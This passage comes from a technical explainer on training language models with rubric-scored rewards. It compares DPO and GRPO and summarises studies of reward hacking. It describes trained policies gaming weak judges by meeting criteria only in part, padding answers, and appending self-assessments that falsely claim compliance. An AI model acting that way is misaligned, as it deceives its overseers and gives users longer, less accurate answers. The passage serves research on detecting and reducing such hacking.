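This gives eight combinations. Before training, the developers would count how often each trait appears in the chosen and rejected answers, and afterwards they would measure how often it appears in the policy's answers. The judge's effect is the average difference within the four pairs of runs that differ only in the judge, and the other two effects are calculated the same way. If the choice of judge matters only when the answers come from the pool, self-preference is a likely reason. For each source of answers, the developers would also do one run with labels chosen by coin toss, to measure how much the policy changes when the labels carry no preference.

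Small shifts can also come from chance in training, so each run needs repeating. Training each of the eight combinations and two coin-toss controls three times makes 30 runs. At RLCF's scale and on the same hardware, the training would take about 90 hours. Scoring would take about 160 more, with two judges, two sources of answers and five scores per criterion.

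## What happens when a model is trained directly on rubric scores?

The model's rubric score rises, and its answers usually improve for a while. If training continues, the score often keeps rising after the answers stop improving, because the model learns to produce answers that the judge overrates or that have faults the rubric doesn't penalise. Preference pairs can contain the same scoring errors, but a model trained on scores for its latest answers has repeated chances to exploit them.

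### How GRPO turns scores into updates

In online reinforcement learning, each fresh answer's score is the reward, so developers don't need to build pairs. The usual algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has the policy write several answers to each instruction and compares each answer with the others in its group. If answer $i$ has reward $r_i$, and the group's rewards have mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$, the answer's advantage is

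$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}.$$

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a stronger effect the further the advantage is from zero. In the table, the three emails that decline a meeting form one group, scored first with the word-counting program and then by the judge's reading alone.

| Email | Score with program | Advantage | Score from reading alone | Advantage |
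|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89.1 | +1.14 | 84.1 | +0.48 |
| B (too long) | 80.0 | +0.15 | 88.8 | +0.92 |
| C (names no day) | 66.7 | −1.29 | 64.2 | −1.39 |

With the program, training pushes A up strongly and C down strongly. It also pushes B up slightly, even though B breaks the word limit, because C is so much worse. DPO would use only the order of two emails, while GRPO uses all three and the differences between their scores. The emails also come from the current policy, so it gets feedback on the mistakes it makes now instead of those it made before training. The separate criteria are still combined into a single number, as they are in a pair.

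Dividing by the standard deviation can turn tiny score differences into large advantages. If three emails score 89.1, 89.0 and 88.9, their advantages are +1.22, 0 and −1.22, the same as if the scores were 10 points apart, even though the differences may be pure noise. A developer who builds preference pairs can drop such cases by requiring a minimum score gap, but basic GRPO has no such filter.

The greater risk is that online training can amplify the judge's mistakes. When the judge counts words by reading alone, training reinforces the overlong email B most strongly. That mistake produces a few bad pairs in a fixed dataset, but in online training it leads to more long emails in the next batch. The judge overrates some of those too, so the model's tendency to write overlong emails can grow.

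### What did Rubrics as Rewards gain?

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO with rubrics written for each question in medicine and science. Compared with training on a judge's direct ratings of answers, its best version achieved relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of difficult science questions. The first version of the paper (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported gains of 28% and 13%.

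The policy in that version was Qwen2.5-7B without instruction training. It generated 16 answers per question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. OpenAI's o3-mini or GPT-4o wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question using a reference answer. The table shows the results with GPT-4o's rubrics.

| Reward | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.082 | 0.303 |
| Rating from 1 to 10, no rubric | 0.249 | 0.341 |
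| Rating against the reference answer | 0.316 | 0.378 |
| Same general rubric for every question | 0.247 | 0.349 |
| Specific rubric, weighted sum | 0.298 | 0.303 |
| Specific rubric, one overall rating | 0.319 | 0.366 |

A general rubric was no better than a plain rating on HealthBench, so the specific criteria helped. But a judge that directly compared answers with the reference answer did almost as well as the best rubric. Much of the rubric's advantage over a plain rating may therefore come from information in the reference answer rather than from dividing the judgement into criteria.

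In the best method, the judge read the whole rubric and then gave one overall rating from 1 to 10, so it wasn't strictly a checklist. Adding up separate verdicts on each item gave smaller gains on HealthBench and none on GPQA-Diamond, although GPQA-Diamond scores varied a good deal between runs. The 13% gain came from o3-mini's rubrics with an overall rating, which scored 0.386.

In a separate experiment on HealthBench questions, removing the criteria about pitfalls raised the score from 0.372 to 0.384, so those criteria didn't help. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models struggle to predict the failures that matter most. A rubric may therefore cover what an answer should include better than what it should avoid.

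### How much of a rising score is real?

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI tested this in May 2026 by comparing a training judge with a stronger panel of three frontier models that played no part in training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions. For each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini, a fairly weak judge, and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, the policy answered 300 test questions, and the panel graded its answers with the same rubrics.

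The researchers looked at newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training judge passed at one test but had failed 25 steps earlier. Their exploitation rate is

$$\frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members fail}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}.$$

With the weak judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The count included only credits that no panel member approved, so the true share of undeserved credits could be higher.

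The rate can rise even if the judge makes no more mistakes than before. If 30 newly credited criteria are undeserved at every test, while the number of deserved ones falls from 47 to 16 as the easy improvements run out, the rate rises from 39% to 65%. But the other results point to real harm. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score for the policy rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising.

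HealthBench, which neither the training judge nor the panel scored, showed a similar pattern. With the weak judge, the policy improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain (the paper reports 25%). With the strong judge, it ended at 0.316. Even training with the weak judge improved on the original model on this test, but stopping at step 200 would have given a higher score.

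Using a larger policy didn't prevent the problem. In medical runs with the weak judge, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so small differences between runs could be due to chance.

### Three ways to earn undeserved credit

The researchers collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge passed a criterion and the whole panel failed it. They had GPT-5.4 describe each mistake without mentioning the subject, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. The table illustrates the three types with invented criteria for the email example.

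| Type | Share of cases | Criterion | Text that wrongly passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer meets only part of the criterion | 36.0% | Declines the meeting and gives a reason | "I can't make it on Tuesday." |
| The judge infers something the answer never states | 34.6% | Apologises for declining | "Thank you for the kind invitation, but I can't come." |
| The judge matches the topic or a related idea | 29.4% | Proposes a specific day | "Let's find another time soon." |

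The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. The policy apparently produced more answers that exploited the judge's existing weaknesses, rather than finding a new kind of trick.

Some of these mistakes look preventable. In 32.9% of cases, the judge accepted one part of a criterion that required several, the error that atomic criteria are meant to avoid. Splitting "declines the meeting and gives a reason" into two questions would make this error less likely. But the study doesn't test this, and splitting criteria would do little about inferred statements or vague matches.

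### Can a correct judge still reward worse answers?

A better judge can't penalise a fault that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the final medical model trained with the strong judge against the original model on 500 questions, and rate both models' answers from 1 to 7. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't.

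| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded saying more. Criteria that required an answer to contain something, such as a fact, a warning or a certain style, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that required it to be correct or to leave something out carried 8.6%. During training, answers went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind of criteria to 42.5%, but the share they met of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

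Answers that met more of the criteria that rewarded content made more claims, including more false ones. But the proportion of claims that were false had almost no relation to how many of these criteria an answer met, so the extra errors seem to come mainly from saying more. These are correlations, and the researchers didn't train a policy on a more balanced rubric to test the explanation.

The prompt for the judgement "without a rubric" also wasn't neutral. It named five qualities, including conciseness, and told the judges to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. A different prompt might have penalised long answers less. The fall in factual correctness is harder to dismiss, but no doctors compared the two models' answers, so we don't know which they would have preferred.

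The conflict was weaker on HealthBench questions. The trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, and the panel preferred the original model on 57% of the questions where both judging methods picked a winner. Criteria about correctness or things to avoid carry 22.5% of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics, which fits the explanation, although the questions differ too.

### When answers vouch for themselves

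A judge may also give an answer credit for claiming that it followed the instructions. Liu and Wang saw this when they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct online with several rubric judges. They used the same instructions as in their DPO experiment, so the two can be compared directly. The average also includes IFBench and Arena-Hard.

| Judge | IFEval, DPO | IFEval, GRPO | MulDimIF, DPO | MulDimIF, GRPO | Average, DPO | Average, GRPO |
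|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.0 | 77.0 | 51.7 | 51.7 | 53.9 | 53.9 |
| Rubric-RM | 78.9 | 80.0 | 54.3 | 51.3 | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| Rubric-ARM | 80.3 | 73.8 | 54.4 | 39.3 | 55.5 | 51.8 |
| ReVeR | 81.7 | 81.1 | 58.7 | 58.7 | 57.9 | 56.6 |
| ReVeR with retrained writer | 82.3 | 80.9 | 56.5 | 55.6 | 57.4 | 57.4 |

Training with Rubric-ARM's judge improved the model under DPO but seriously damaged it under GRPO. Of the GRPO policy's 541 IFEval answers, 133 ended with a summary or self-assessment, and 56 of those included an explicit claim to have followed the instructions. The starting model's answers contained one such claim, and those of each policy trained online with ReVeR contained at most two.

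Most of the drop on IFEval came from the text around the answer. On the strictest score, the trained policy met every requirement in 63.4% of answers, down from 72.1% before training. On a looser score, which also tries removing the first line, the last line and any bold or italic markers, it met every requirement in 75.4%. For example, an answer that must end with an exact phrase fails the strictest score if the model then adds a sentence praising its own compliance.

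On Arena-Hard, the same policy gained 9.1 points, or 2.5 after adjusting for style. A developer who looked only at that test would have thought training had gone well.

Liu and Wang point out that a judge without tools can check such a claim only by reading the answer, whereas ReVeR's judge can count words with a program. That may be part of the explanation, but it isn't sufficient, because Rubric-RM also lacks tools and its policy made only one explicit claim. That policy did, however, fail 34% of capitalisation requirements on MulDimIF, compared with 4% for the starting model.

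In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect by introducing a known bias. One judge scored answers from Qwen3-4B normally, and another added 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer included self-praise. The table compares training with and without this bonus.

| Training | HealthBench | IFBench |
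|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 31.7 |
| Normal rubric reward | 47.4 | 33.3 |
| Rubric reward plus bonus for self-praise | 36.1 | 23.7 |

Each column shows separate models, trained on health or instruction-following tasks to match the test. The bonus turned a gain into a loss in both cases. This is good evidence that a judge's bias can cause the damage, although real biases may be much smaller than this one.

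Some biases also take a long time to show, so a short trial run could miss them. On the instruction-following tasks, a planted preference for certain words took hold around step 116, while self-praise took until about step 478. Biases that correlated with good answers early in training tended to take hold sooner. Two of the eight combinations of bias and task produced no visible hacking.

Training on a rubric can raise scores without making answers longer. Rao and Callison-Burch trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on instructions with about seven expert-written criteria each, using Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. At the best checkpoint, the score on 81 validation instructions had risen from 0.756 to 0.795, while the average answer had shrunk from 1,097 to 733 tokens. The criteria concerned specific instructions, such as format and phrasing, so they may have done less to reward added facts and warnings.

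The evidence of real improvement is fairly weak, though. The researchers used the same 81 instructions to choose the best of ten checkpoints and to measure the gain. When GPT-5.4-mini graded new answers, the gain was 0.023 and could easily have been due to chance. Answer length showed no steady trend over the 50 training steps, so the shorter answers may partly reflect the choice of checkpoint.

A policy could also learn a more general strategy than any of these tricks, which is to look for whatever its judge rewards. Correcting one bias in the judge then wouldn't be enough, because the policy would look for another.

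### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The best-supported remedy is a more accurate judge. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the exploitation rate stayed at about a fifth with the strong judge but reached nearly two-thirds with the weak one. The strong judge also roughly halved the fall in overall quality as rated without the rubric. But it costs considerably more to run, and it can't add criteria that the rubric is missing.

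Randomly dropping criteria works with the judge a developer already has. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random part of each rubric from the reward at every training step, using the same reduced rubric for all 16 answers in a group so that their scores stayed comparable. As a result, a trick that satisfies one criterion earns a reward only some of the time. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the policy's answers on HealthBench's harder questions and on ResearchQA. The table compares training with full rubrics to training with about half the criteria dropped.

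| Policy and field | Best score, full rubric | Best score, half dropped | Late average, full rubric | Late average, half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 31.5 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 69.8 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 28.8 | 23.2 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 63.4 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 19.8 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 52.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

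Dropping criteria raised the late average, which covers steps 400 to 600, in five of the six cases but usually made little difference to the best score. Its main benefit is therefore to slow the decline. On science questions, the 8-billion-parameter policy still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 with the full rubric. The method needs no extra judge calls. These results come from only one run per condition.

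Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, so dropping one criterion may leave a near-copy in place. If each of two copies has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together improved the late scores further for every policy size. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers did worse than no change, with a late medical average of 27.0. This is a reason for caution about the similar weighting in *Check Your Work*, although the two studies used different methods and tests.

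Stopping earlier is another way to avoid the decline, if developers can tell when to stop. The weak judge's own score was no help, because it was highest at or near the end of training in every run. Mahmoud and colleagues instead used the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the prompt, had the policy write answers, and measured

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x, C)\big],$$

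where $x$ is the question, $C$ the rubric, $y$ an answer written with the rubric in view, and $\ell$ the answer's average log-probability per token. The gap is usually negative. When it is close to zero, the policy finds these answers nearly as likely without the rubric as with it, which suggests that it has learned what the rubric asks for.

This gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 within each run, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. In the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping where the gap peaked lost at most 0.13% of the best panel score, while stopping where the judge's score peaked lost 0.45% to 1.81%. The measure works, but its benefit was small in those runs. It would help more in a case like the science runs with dropout, where quality fell steeply, but nobody has tested it there. It also can't detect a bad rubric, because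 its target is answers written to satisfy that rubric.

Checking with programs first modestly reduces false passes. Yu and colleagues tested their judge for image questions on 1,000 deliberately faulty answers. Removing the programs raised its false-pass rate from 18.0% to 21.2% on answers designed to fool it, and from 11.5% to 15.1% on answers that never stated a final choice. Accuracy on ordinary answers was 95.0% with programs and 95.3% without, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the benefit. Programs don't eliminate false passes, and this test didn't measure how they affect a policy during training.

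The evidence for RLCF's universal criterion, which requires a direct answer without off-topic material, is weaker. Viswanathan and colleagues added it in response to a failure in early experiments, but that doesn't show how much it helped. It could counter some of the pressure to include more material, provided the judge applies it well and it still carries enough weight in a long list of criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues mention another system whose developers added criteria against hacking after its models wrote long self-evaluations to fool the judge.

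Updating the criteria during training is the best fit for the problem, because a rubric written beforehand can't anticipate every habit the policy will develop. If the emails start to include claims about their own length, a developer can add a criterion against that. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest updating rubrics and giving more weight to criteria about faults as next steps, but they tested neither. An automatic rubric writer that keeps adding things for answers to include could even make them longer.

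### Is DPO safer, or does it just apply less pressure?

In Liu and Wang's comparison, DPO improved the average with all four judges, while GRPO lowered it with Rubric-ARM. But DPO has no built-in protection against wrong labels. Viswanathan and colleagues suspected reward hacking while developing RLCF, which trains with DPO. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, training on the judged pairs made answers longer.

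DPO can apply less pressure than GRPO even with more judgements. Liu and Wang sampled about 173,000 answers to build their DPO pairs, and about 130,000 during GRPO. The important difference is when the policy wrote them. The starting model wrote every DPO answer before training, and it claimed to have followed the instructions in only 1 of 541 IFEval answers. At that rate, about 320 of the 173,000 answers would contain such a claim, and even fewer would end up in a pair. In GRPO, a rewarded claim becomes more common in later batches, where it can earn a reward again.

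DPO therefore seems safer mainly because its data is fixed. That advantage shrinks when developers repeat DPO with fresh answers and the same judge. Online training isn't always harmful, since the version of ReVeR with a retrained writer averaged 57.4 with both DPO and online training.

The comparison can't show whether the DPO loss itself offers any protection, because the two methods also differed in learning rate and in the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and DPO had an added term that directly encouraged the chosen answers. A fairer test would use the same judge and compare DPO and GRPO policies that had moved equally far from the starting model. It would also include DPO with pairs rebuilt at regular intervals, to separate the effect of the loss from the effect of fresh answers.

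Fixed pairs have a practical advantage because developers can inspect them before training. If 5% of the chosen answers claim to have followed the instructions but only 1% of the rejected ones do, developers can remove those pairs or correct the judge first. In online training, they must keep looking for such habits while the policy is learning them.
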